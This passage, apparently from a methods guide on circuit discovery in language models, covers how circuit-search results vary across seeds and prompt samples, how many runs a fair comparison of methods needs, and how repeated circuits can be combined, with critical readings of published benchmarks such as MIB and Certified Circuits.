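1. The number of runs, including any that failed or that the researcher discarded, and the reason for each exclusion.
2. What changed between runs: prompts, corrupted prompts, starting mask, mask noise, edge order or other settings. "Different seeds" is not enough.
3. The number of prompts used for finding, choosing and scoring circuits, and whether these sets overlap.
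4. The total number of edges in the graph, the number in each circuit, and the rule for the cutoff.
5. The faithfulness of every run, or the mean and standard deviation if there are too many to list, with the ablation method and the unit. Any ± sign needs a label.
6. The mean pairwise Jaccard index at a fixed circuit size, its chance level, and an interval based on resampling runs. With fewer than about five runs, the individual pairwise values should replace the interval.
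7. How the researcher chose the circuit in the diagram, how many candidates there were, and how its score compares with the average.
8. A file with every run's circuit and its edge scores or mask values from before the cutoff, so that others can calculate measures the paper left out.

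## Comparing two methods when both vary

Researchers who propose a new search method usually report that it beats an older one. Run-to-run variation can create such a result or hide it. Suppose two methods find equally faithful circuits on average, and each method's KL divergence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.035. If a researcher runs each method once, the scores will differ by about 0.04 on average, although neither method is better. If one method is better by 0.03, the worse one will still score better in 27% of single-run comparisons. Averaging three runs of each method reduces this to 15%.

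When circuits found with two kinds of prompt differ, the random seed may also contribute to the difference. Bhaskar and colleagues searched CodeLlama-13B for a circuit that evaluates expressions like "True and not False", once with instructions in the prompt and once with worked examples. The two circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges and shared 653, for a Jaccard index of 0.35. The researchers ran one seed per setting because of the compute required. On GPT-2 small, two seeds on the same prompts usually gave an index of only 0.5 to 0.7, so part of the difference between the CodeLlama circuits may come from the search. A second seed for each kind of prompt would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the seed.

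### How many runs a difference needs

The usual test for a difference between two means is the t-test. With $n$ independent runs of each method and equal spread $s$, it calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s\sqrt{2/n}}.$$

With three runs of each method, $t$ must exceed 2.78 for a difference to be significant at the 5% level, so the measured difference must exceed $2.78 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 2.3$ standard deviations, or 0.079 if the standard deviation is 0.035. A true difference of 0.03 would be significant only about 13% of the time, and when it was, the measured difference would usually be much larger than 0.03.

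The number of runs needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability (80% power) is roughly

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation. For $\delta = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.035$ this gives 21.4, and having to estimate the spread from the runs adds about one more. The researcher therefore needs about 22 runs of each method. Detecting half the difference would take about four times as many.

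| Runs of each method | Measured difference needed to pass | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.032 |

A difference can also pass the test but be too small to matter. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend estimating the probability that one method beats the other in a single comparison. They suggest treating an improvement as meaningful when this probability reaches 0.75. In the example, a true difference of 0.03 gives a probability of 0.73, just below that threshold. They also advise varying as many sources of randomness as possible, because a new sample of data often changes a result more than a new initialization does.

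### Taking differences on the same prompts

Some samples of prompts are harder than others for any method. If both methods search the same samples, the researcher can subtract their scores sample by sample, which removes the variation they share. Here is an invented example with five samples:

| Prompt sample | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
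| 3 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The means are 0.24 and 0.27, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.043. A test that ignores the pairing gives $t = 1.1$, which is far from significant. The five differences have a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the paired test gives $t = 6.7$ and a 95% confidence interval for the mean difference of about 0.018 to 0.042.

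The benefit of pairing depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the two methods' scores across samples, and is zero when $\rho$ is zero. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. To detect a difference of 0.03 when $\sigma$ is 0.035, a researcher needs about 13 pairs if $\rho$ is 0.5, seven if it is 0.8 and five if it is 0.9.

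Pairing runs can cancel only the variation that comes from the prompts. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.035 combines 0.030 from the prompts, which affects both methods equally, with 0.018 from each method's own randomness. The differences then have a standard deviation of $0.018\sqrt{2} \approx 0.025$, and eight pairs are enough instead of 22 separate runs of each method. Giving both programs the same seed number helps only if the seed controls the choice of prompts, because the methods use their other random numbers in unrelated ways.

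### Equal sizes or whole curves

Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so a fair comparison has to account for size. Bhaskar and colleagues gave no error bars when they compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP. They explained that each run reaches its target sparsity only approximately, so they could not measure the spread at exactly the same sparsity. For Edge Pruning, adjusting the final rounding threshold brings runs to the same sparsity, and runs that end close to the target need only a small adjustment.

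The alternative is to compare faithfulness over many sizes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which does this with two scores. If $f(k)$ is the rescaled faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges, the scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task more strongly, even when they exceed the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that match the model more closely, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate both by measuring circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines.

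Small circuits have little influence on these scores. With the ten sizes used, the circuit with half the edges has a weight of 0.40, while all the circuits with 2% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of 0.034. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's performance at sizes up to 2% and matched the model perfectly from 5% would therefore have a CMD of 0.034, close to the best published scores for IOI in GPT-2 small. Researchers who want circuits with 1–2% of the edges should also compare faithfulness at those sizes.

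### A learned mask against an attribution method

EAP-IG has no spread on a fixed set of prompts, but its score can change with the prompts, so treating it as exact can be misleading when comparing it with an average over several mask seeds. Suppose EAP-IG has a KL divergence of 0.27, and ten mask seeds average 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The standard error of that average is 0.011, so the difference of 0.03 seems significant ($t = 2.7$) if EAP-IG's score is treated as exact.

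This test shows only that the mask does better on average for these prompts. If a new sample of prompts typically moved each method's score by 0.030, independently of the other, the standard error of the difference would be 0.044, and we could conclude little from the result about which method is better in general. Repeating EAP-IG a hundred times on the same prompts would not help, because it would give the same score every time and we still wouldn't know how much its score varies between samples.

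Both methods therefore have to run on several prompt samples. The simplest design is to run EAP-IG once and the mask once, with a new seed, on each sample. If there is time for more seeds per sample, the researcher should average the mask's scores within each sample before taking the difference. The number of observations is still the number of samples, as explained with the two-level variance formula.

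### A design for a fair comparison

1. Fix the model, the graph, the task, the corrupted partner of each prompt and the ablation method. The ablation used in the search should match the one in the test, or the comparison will favour whichever method was trained for the test. In MIB, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small when it searched with corrupted prompts, as in the test, and 0.29 when it searched with averages.
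2. Choose the main score and the circuit size, or the range of sizes, before looking at any results.
3. Give both methods the same validation prompts and the same number of attempts at tuning, then freeze their settings. If one method gets nine equally good settings to try and the other gets one, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.035, the best of the nine will look about 0.05 better by chance.
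4. Run both methods on a few prompt samples to estimate the standard deviation of the differences, and use it to decide how many samples the full comparison needs.
5. Draw that many new samples and run both methods on each, with a new seed wherever a method uses one. Samples of equal size matter here too, because a slow method given fewer prompts is at a disadvantage.
6. Score every circuit on the same test prompts, which neither the search nor the tuning has used. Subtract the scores within each sample, and report the mean difference with its 95% interval and the number of failed runs.
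7. Repeat the comparison on other tasks and models, and report each separately before averaging.

Giving both methods the same number of attempts in step 3 doesn't mean they use the same amount of compute. A researcher who wants to compare them at equal compute could let the faster one use more prompts, but that is a different question and belongs in a separate comparison.

### What published comparisons report

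The same checks apply to four comparisons that later papers often build on. The most recent is a 2025 competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises it.

| Comparison | Repeated runs | Intervals or tests | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC and subnetwork probing, Conmy and colleagues | None reported | None | About 0.046 in AUC, with unknown spread |
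| Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP, Bhaskar and colleagues | None in the comparison, 12 seeds of Edge Pruning elsewhere | None | 0.67 in KL divergence on IOI, well beyond any likely spread |
| MIB, Mueller and colleagues | Three seeds for random circuits, one value per method in the main results | None in the main results | Often 0.01 or less in CMD among the best methods |
| Shared task, Arad and colleagues | None reported | None | Often 0.01 or less in CMD among the best methods |

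Conmy and colleagues tested how well each method recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Their measure, AUC, is 1 if a method ranks every edge of the reference circuit above every other edge, and about 0.5 if it ranks edges at random. They also tested HISP, an older method that ranks whole components by their gradients.

| Task | Search objective | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
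|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Task measure | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Year completion | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Year completion | Task measure | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Python documentation | Task measure | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

ACDC has a higher AUC than subnetwork probing on all three tasks with KL divergence, by 0.045 to 0.047, but on only one task with the task measure. Switching the objective changed ACDC's AUC on year completion by 0.39, far more than its lead over subnetwork probing. Conmy and colleagues accordingly describe the overall results as mixed. Nobody has published how much these AUC values vary between seeds, so we can't say whether a lead of 0.046 exceeds that variation.

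The result still influenced later work. Bhaskar and colleagues left earlier pruning methods out of their experiments because, they write, Conmy and colleagues had found them "to perform much worse than ACDC". This is a strong claim, given that ACDC's lead depends on the objective. The exclusion also meant that Edge Pruning was not compared with subnetwork probing, the existing method most similar to it.

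Edge Pruning's advantage on IOI is much less likely to be due to seed variation. On 200 prompts, its KL divergence was 0.25, against 0.92 for ACDC. Even with three runs of each, a difference of 0.67 would pass the t-test unless the standard deviation were above 0.29, which is larger than Edge Pruning's KL divergence itself. Bhaskar and colleagues describe its faithfulness as "remarkably consistent" over 12 seeds, so a spread that large is very unlikely. With 400 prompts, the scores were 0.22 and 0.88. Seed variation matters more on the simpler tasks, such as pronouns and the single-template version of IOI, where the paper describes the methods as close at low sparsity. Repeated runs would be needed to interpret small gaps on those tasks.

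MIB has some of the features of a fair design. Every method uses the same corrupted partners, and the final scores come from a private test set with names that don't appear in the public IOI data. The largest differences between methods are also convincing. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, methods that select whole components range from 0.27 to 0.38, and the best edge methods have 0.02 or 0.03.

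The order among those best methods is less certain. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG, in the version that interpolates the input, performs best on average. Its mean CMD over the 11 combinations of model and task in their table is 0.068, compared with 0.075 for EAP. That lead depends on IOI in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15. Without that combination, EAP has the better mean, 0.068 compared with 0.073 for EAP-IG. On CPR, EAP-IG beats EAP in all 11 combinations, often by a wide margin, so its advantage there is unlikely to be due to noise.

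MIB has 1,000 private test prompts for IOI, but only 50 for multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. If individual prompts vary equally on both tasks, the error from sampling test prompts is about 4.5 times as large on the multiple-choice task. On that task, uniform gradient sampling, a learned-mask method, had a CMD of 0.20 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG, both reported without confidence intervals.

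MIB also includes a model with a known circuit, following InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a set of small transformers trained to implement known algorithms. The best AUC on MIB's model was 0.81 and the next best was 0.78. Random scores should average about 0.50, but their published AUC is 0.44. This difference of 0.06 suggests that chance alone can move the AUC by more than the 0.03 between first and second place. The ranking might also change with a different model, since MIB has only one with a known circuit. Exact edge-by-edge patching had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02), but its AUC on the model with the known circuit was only 0.28.

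### Small margins in the shared task

The shared task extended the benchmark to eight new methods from three teams. Arad and colleagues found "no clear winner", because the best method depended on the score. Many methods also ran on only some of the models. One team's three methods have results for only three of the 11 combinations, so their averages can't be compared with those of methods that ran on all 11.

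One entry includes enough detail to check its margins. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, started from EAP-IG scores and used an optimisation program to choose all the edges at once. The usual greedy procedure adds the highest-ranked edges one by one, working back from the output. They also required a minimum share of edges with positive scores, and tuned that share separately for each model and task on the validation prompts. The table gives CMD, so lower is better.

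| Model and task | Greedy, validation | New, validation | Greedy, test | New, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0411 | 0.0370 | 0.0308 | 0.0294 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0254 | 0.0242 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0564 | 0.0590 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 |
| Qwen-2.5, object colours | 0.1403 | 0.1348 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 |
| Gemma-2, object colours | 0.1234 | 0.1047 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 |
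| Gemma-2, school science | 0.0417 | 0.0477 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 |

On the public test prompts, the new method is better in four of the six cases, by 0.0004 to 0.0026, but worse by 0.0013 on average over all six. In two cases, the ranking of the two methods reverses between the validation and test prompts. In the four cases where the new method is better, the greedy method's score changes by 0.004 to 0.044 between validation and test, which in each case is at least five times the new method's margin.

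The four improvements could still be real. Both methods are scored on the same test prompts, so much of that change may cancel in the difference between their scores. The researchers could check this without a new search by resampling the test prompts with replacement and recalculating both scores on each resample. That would give an interval for the difference between these particular circuits, but comparing the methods in general would still require new samples of search prompts. Nikankin and colleagues themselves describe the gains in faithfulness from the optimisation program as modest.

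Comparing a new method with figures from an earlier paper makes pairing impossible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, an attribution method that changes how gradients pass through the model, on MIB's tasks for Llama 3.1. It averaged RelP's scores over three seeds and took the other methods' scores from the MIB paper. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. Averaging three runs gives a better estimate than a single run, but the older scores have no matching runs to subtract. Rerunning at least the strongest competitor on the same prompts would provide them.

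For benchmarks with many tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends bootstrap intervals that resample runs separately within each task, and plots of the share of runs that reach each possible score. It also suggests averaging only the middle half of the scores, so that a few extreme results don't decide the ranking. In the shared task, Nikankin and colleagues' entry has a CMD of 0.45 on object colours in Llama 3.1 and at most 0.08 on the other eight combinations of task and model it covers. That one case raises its plain average from 0.034 to 0.08. The failure should still appear in the results, since it matters to anyone who studies that model.

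### Whether stability counts as a merit

A method that returns nearly the same circuit on every sample is more useful to someone who can run it only once, and it makes a published circuit easier for others to check. Wu and colleagues recommend CEAP partly for this stability. They point out that CEAP is about as faithful as EAP-IG, so its stability doesn't come from choosing edges that are irrelevant to the task.

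That condition is essential because a method can be stable and wrong. A program that ignored the prompts and always returned the same 325 edges would have a Jaccard index of 1. In a more realistic example, Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two attention heads is enough to produce the output. HISP found neither head, and ACDC found only the one it tested last. Each method would repeat its mistake on every run.

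More data can likewise make a method more consistent without making it better. Bhaskar and colleagues increased the number of IOI prompts from 200 to 100,000. This should make EAP's average scores vary much less, yet the KL divergence of its circuit rose from 3.47 to 3.78, while Edge Pruning's fell from 0.25 to 0.20. These are single runs, so the small changes may be noise, but the gap between the methods is too large to be noise. EAP's main problem on this task is a systematic error in its scores, which averaging over prompts doesn't remove.

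Low overlap across seeds is not always a defect. If the model contains several circuits that each do the task, a search that returns different ones gives more information about the model than one that always returns the same circuit. Stability also depends on the objective, as the experiments with different mask losses showed, so rewarding stability could favour objectives that keep many edges unrelated to the task.

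Stability should therefore not be added to faithfulness in a single score. A reasonable rule is to set a minimum faithfulness, then compare overlap at equal circuit sizes among the methods that reach it. Any difference in overlap needs its own confidence interval. The researcher can leave out one prompt sample at a time for both methods, recalculate the difference between their mean Jaccard indices each time, and apply the jackknife formula to the results. Wu and colleagues used four samples, which would give only four values and a very rough interval.

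When a model's true circuit is known, researchers can separate consistency from correctness by counting how many runs find each edge in that circuit. If every run misses an edge, that suggests a systematic error, which more runs won't correct. The method can find an edge that appears in half the runs, but a single run may miss it.

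## Combining several runs into one circuit

A researcher who has run a search many times can combine the resulting circuits. The intersection keeps only the edges that appear in every run, while the union keeps every edge that appears in any run. As a compromise, a frequency threshold keeps edges found in more than a set share of the runs. Researchers can also average the edge scores across runs and apply the cutoff once, which for an attribution method amounts to pooling the prompts.

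The rule used to combine runs can greatly change the resulting circuit. For the 330 year-completion circuits that Méloux and colleagues collected from GPT-2 small, the union has 464 edges, keeping only edges that appear in at least 80% of the circuits leaves 7, and the intersection is empty.

### Why a combined circuit needs its own test

Suppose a model does a task if either edge A or edge B is open, and each run keeps one of them at random. After 20 runs, the intersection almost certainly contains neither edge, so it fails even though every individual circuit works. The union almost certainly contains both. A majority vote, which keeps edges found in more than half the runs, keeps one of the two unless each appears exactly ten times, in which case it drops both. This happens 18% of the time. With three interchangeable edges, a majority vote drops all three 89% of the time, because each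 appears in only a third of the runs on average.

The union avoids this problem but can be very large. For the 20 DiscoGP circuits on IOI, it covers a fifth of the model's edges. A union can also combine edges that no single run kept together, including some that lower the score of the right answer.

The faithfulness scores of the original runs don't apply to the combined circuit, so it has to be tested separately. The researcher should choose the frequency threshold on validation prompts, score the resulting circuit on unused test prompts, and compare it with single-run circuits of the same size. Voting on each edge separately can also leave edges that aren't on any path from input to output. Chen and colleagues removed such edges from the intersection of their IOI circuits, and the remaining 11 edges still performed the task well.

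The intersection of several circuits does not always work well. In the copying experiments on Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all four word-frequency bands performed poorly on their own, while the edges found in at least three bands recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting several circuits and taking a majority vote.

### Combining masks from three seeds

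Bayazit and colleagues tested combined subnetworks in GPT-2 small. Their masks identify weights or neurons whose removal makes the model forget a few target facts. For each of three sets of facts, they trained masks with three seeds. The weight masks shared only about 3.7% of their union. They then tested removing the union, the intersection, and the part found in at least two of the three masks.

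The table shows how much each removal raised perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct word a lower probability. Before any removal, perplexity averaged about 168 on the target facts, 73 on other facts and 38 on general text.

| Removed part | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, one seed | 1.2% | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Weights, union | 3.1% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
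| Weights, at least two seeds | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Weights, intersection | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |
| Neurons, one seed | 4.8% | +396.0 | +22.3 | +4.1 |
| Neurons, union | 7.2% | +2,743.0 | +86.9 | +6.6 |
| Neurons, at least two seeds | 4.5% | +290.5 | +16.1 | +3.7 |
| Neurons, intersection | 2.7% | +63.9 | +3.5 | +2.4 |

Removing the union of the three weight masks suppressed the target facts about five times as strongly as removing one mask. It also damaged other facts far more (44.9, compared with 0.7 for each mask separately). Each mask had been trained to be harmless only on its own, so there was no reason to expect the union to be harmless.

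The intersection of the weight masks removes about a twelfth as many weights as a single mask and hardly affects the target facts, yet it does five times as much damage to other facts. Apparently, removing some of these weights hurts the model unless removing other weights in the mask offsets the damage. Weights that every seed selects therefore may not work without the rest of their mask. The neuron masks behave more predictably, and smaller combinations have smaller effects.

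The weight results may be unreliable because the paper prints the same combined results for another experiment, which combined masks for different facts instead of different seeds. One of the two sets is probably a copying error. The neuron results appear only once. Bayazit and colleagues suggest using the union as the starting point for further training, which might repair the damage.

### Agreement across pruning settings

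Runs can also differ in their settings. One way to combine such runs is to prune a single attribution graph under many configurations. The graph estimates how strongly each part of the model influences other parts. The researcher records the share of configurations in which each edge survives and keeps only the edges that survive in all of them, which form a consensus circuit. Edges that survive in only some configurations depend on the analyst's choices. In one experiment with 25 configurations, 625 edges survived every time, which was 2.5% of the edges that survived at least once. These consensus edges accounted for about as much of the influence in the graph as all the edges that survived at least once.

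The researcher builds the graph only once, so this takes almost no extra computation, but the agreement is not evidence about new prompts. If the configurations differed only in the cutoff on one ranking, each circuit would contain all the smaller ones, and the consensus would be the smallest circuit. The procedure is informative only to the extent that the configurations rank edges differently. Calculating influence from the graph also doesn't replace running the consensus circuit alone and measuring its faithfulness.

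### Voting over random deletions

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, vote over many random parts of one dataset. They applied this to edges in GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the search, and to channels (groups of units that detect the same feature) in image networks. For each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the procedure works as follows:

1. Start with 50 images of the class and delete each one independently with probability $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which leaves about 20.
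2. Run the ordinary search on the remaining images and record which channels it keeps.
3. Repeat this to guess whether each channel belongs in or out of the circuit, then draw 1,000 new deletions to test the guess.
4. Certify a channel as in or out if the evidence shows that more than a share $\tau = 0.95$ of all possible deletions would give that result. Otherwise abstain, which leaves the channel out of the circuit.

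The statistical test corrects for checking 3,840 channels at once in ResNet-101, the main image network, so a channel needs about 98% of the 1,000 votes to pass.

The guarantee concerns changes to the dataset. Anani and colleagues define a radius

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and state that the certified decisions stay the same after up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples. For the image experiments, $r$ is 1.

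If one image is substituted, the deletions remove it in 60% of samples, so the substitution makes no difference in those samples. It can change the outcome in the other 40%. A channel's inclusion rate can therefore fall by at most 0.4, or by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^r$ for $r$ substitutions. If the rate starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half.

The proof stops there, so it does not prove the full theorem as stated. A channel with an inclusion rate of 0.96 could drop to 0.56 after one substitution. Most samples would still include it, but 0.56 is below the threshold of 0.95, so the procedure would abstain and the channel would leave the circuit. The proof does show that a certified channel cannot move from the majority side of the vote to the minority side. It does not cover channels on which the procedure abstained, so some of these could also enter the circuit.

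Even this weaker guarantee requires the model, the search and its settings to stay the same, the deletions to be independent, and the search not to depend on the order of the examples. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because 1,000 samples only estimate the true inclusion rates. It covers only one change to the set of 50 images, whereas a new sample would replace all 50, and it doesn't guarantee that the circuit is faithful.

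The radii for GPT-2 small are much larger, at 9 for the main IOI result and up to 59 on other tests. They come from deleting 95% or 99% of the prompts. Each task has only 100 prompts for the search, so deleting 99% leaves one prompt per sample on average and about 37% of samples empty. If an empty sample counted as a vote against every edge, no edge could reach even the lowest threshold used, 0.85. The program must therefore treat empty samples differently. If it redraws until at least one prompt remains, the deletions are no longer independent and the formula for $r$ doesn't apply.

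### What an IoU of 0.973 measures

Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 40 seeds on 100 ImageNet classes. The mean pairwise IoU (Jaccard index) was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. Circuit size cannot explain this overlap, because the most accurate certified circuits kept about a third of the channels, and two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of about 0.2.

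But every seed used the same 50 images for a given class, and only the 1,000 random deletions changed. With more deletions, each run would estimate the same inclusion rates more precisely, and the index would approach 1 even if the images were unrepresentative. The ordinary search has no random step, so it would score 1 on this test. The result shows that 1,000 deletions are enough to make the vote nearly the same across seeds, but not that the procedure solves the instability Méloux and colleagues found when the prompts or settings changed.

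A direct test would draw two separate sets of 50 images from the same class, run the full procedure on each and compare the circuits. In the closest experiment, Anani and colleagues repeated the search on images that differed from the original ones, for example in background, pose or weather. The certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap with their ImageNet counterparts than the ordinary circuits did with theirs. This is better evidence that abstaining removes components that depend on the particular images, although they made the comparison at the circuit size where certification had its largest advantage in accuracy.

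The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would score 100%. On ImageNet, certified circuits reached 95% with 34% of the channels, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits with 70% of the channels and 78% for the full model. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%. The circuits therefore disagreed with the model on at least 87% of those images, which means they are not faithful to it on that dataset.

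On IOI, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the edges for perfect accuracy, compared with 30% for EAP-IG. For each language task, Anani and colleagues reported the best of nine combinations of deletion rate and threshold, which gave their method extra chances to do well. On all five image datasets, certification was more accurate than a simple majority vote over the same number of samples, so the strict threshold seems to improve accuracy beyond what repeated sampling achieves alone.

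### Dropping edges with unreliable scores

Nikankin and colleagues use repeated sampling earlier in the search, to filter edge scores before building the circuit. From a dataset of $N$ prompts, they draw ten bootstrap datasets of $N$ prompts each and calculate EAP-IG scores on all ten. For each edge, they take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its ten scores and form the interval

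$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}.$$

An edge is kept only if its whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the same side as the mean. The usual selection then uses the mean as the edge's score.

The filter is meant to remove edges whose sign is uncertain. A positive score means the edge helps with the task, and a negative score means it hinders it. Excluding edges with a mean score very close to zero, 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small had positive scores on some of the ten datasets and negative scores on others. For the object-colour questions in Qwen-2.5, 6.5% did.

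The interval is too narrow for this purpose because the standard deviation over bootstrap datasets already estimates how much the score would change with a new sample of prompts. Suppose an edge has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30, so the sign of the score is uncertain. Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$ narrows the interval to 0.04 to 0.16, and the edge passes if the threshold is zero. An edge with no real effect would pass more than half the time. Drawing more bootstrap datasets makes the filter more lenient, although it adds no new prompts.

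On the validation prompts, the filter improved CPR, which is higher when the circuit performs the task well, in all six combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 small on IOI, it rose from 2.93 to 3.19. But CMD, which measures distance from the full model's behaviour, got worse in four of the six, rising from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. This is likely because the filter favours edges that reliably help with the task, while the full model also contains edges that hurt performance. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used the filter only in their CPR entry, together with the optimisation program. On the public test prompts, that entry beat the greedy baseline in four of the six cases.

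Mondorf and colleagues (2025), another team in the shared task, averaged scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a version of Edge Pruning, with equal weights, in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*. Arad and colleagues describe how this version of Edge Pruning started its mask from EAP-IG scores, which should make it converge faster. Mondorf and colleagues report better CPR and CMD from combining averaging with this starting point than from using either alone, but acknowledge that equal weights may not make the best use of the methods. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between methods, but not those they share, and starting Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores could pass on some of EAP-IG's errors.

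### What the repetitions cost

Voting over a thousand samples can be fast. On ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues timed one ordinary search at 1.007 seconds and 1,000 separate searches at 1,007 seconds. They reduced the total to 2.42 seconds by calculating each image's scores once and reusing them. This works because the search averages scores over images, so deleting images changes only which scores enter the average. EAP-IG averages over prompts in the same way, so the shortcut also works for certification and the bootstrap filter in language models.

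Learned-mask methods and ACDC have no such shortcut, because how they treat one edge depends on how they have already treated others. At the speeds Bhaskar and colleagues measured on 200 IOI prompts, 1,000 runs would take 32 days with Edge Pruning and 217 days with ACDC. Fewer runs may be enough, since Anani and colleagues calculate that 53 to 154 samples can certify a component for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, provided every sample agrees. Even so, 154 runs of Edge Pruning would take about five days.

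### When to publish the distribution instead

A single combined circuit is useful for someone who needs to run it or edit the model, provided the combined circuit itself passes testing at a reasonable size. If no combination does, or if the result depends heavily on the frequency threshold, it is better to publish the selection frequencies and all the circuits used to compute them, so readers can choose which edges to use. Someone drawing a diagram may want only the most frequent edges, while someone planning an edit also needs to know about rarer ones that could serve as backups.

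Results for different behaviours should stay separate. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, the edges present in every run differed between image classes, so a single list for all classes would have hidden those differences.

The number of runs limits what a frequency of zero can show. If an edge appears in none of 20 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its selection probability is still about 14%. With 100 runs, the limit is about 3%.
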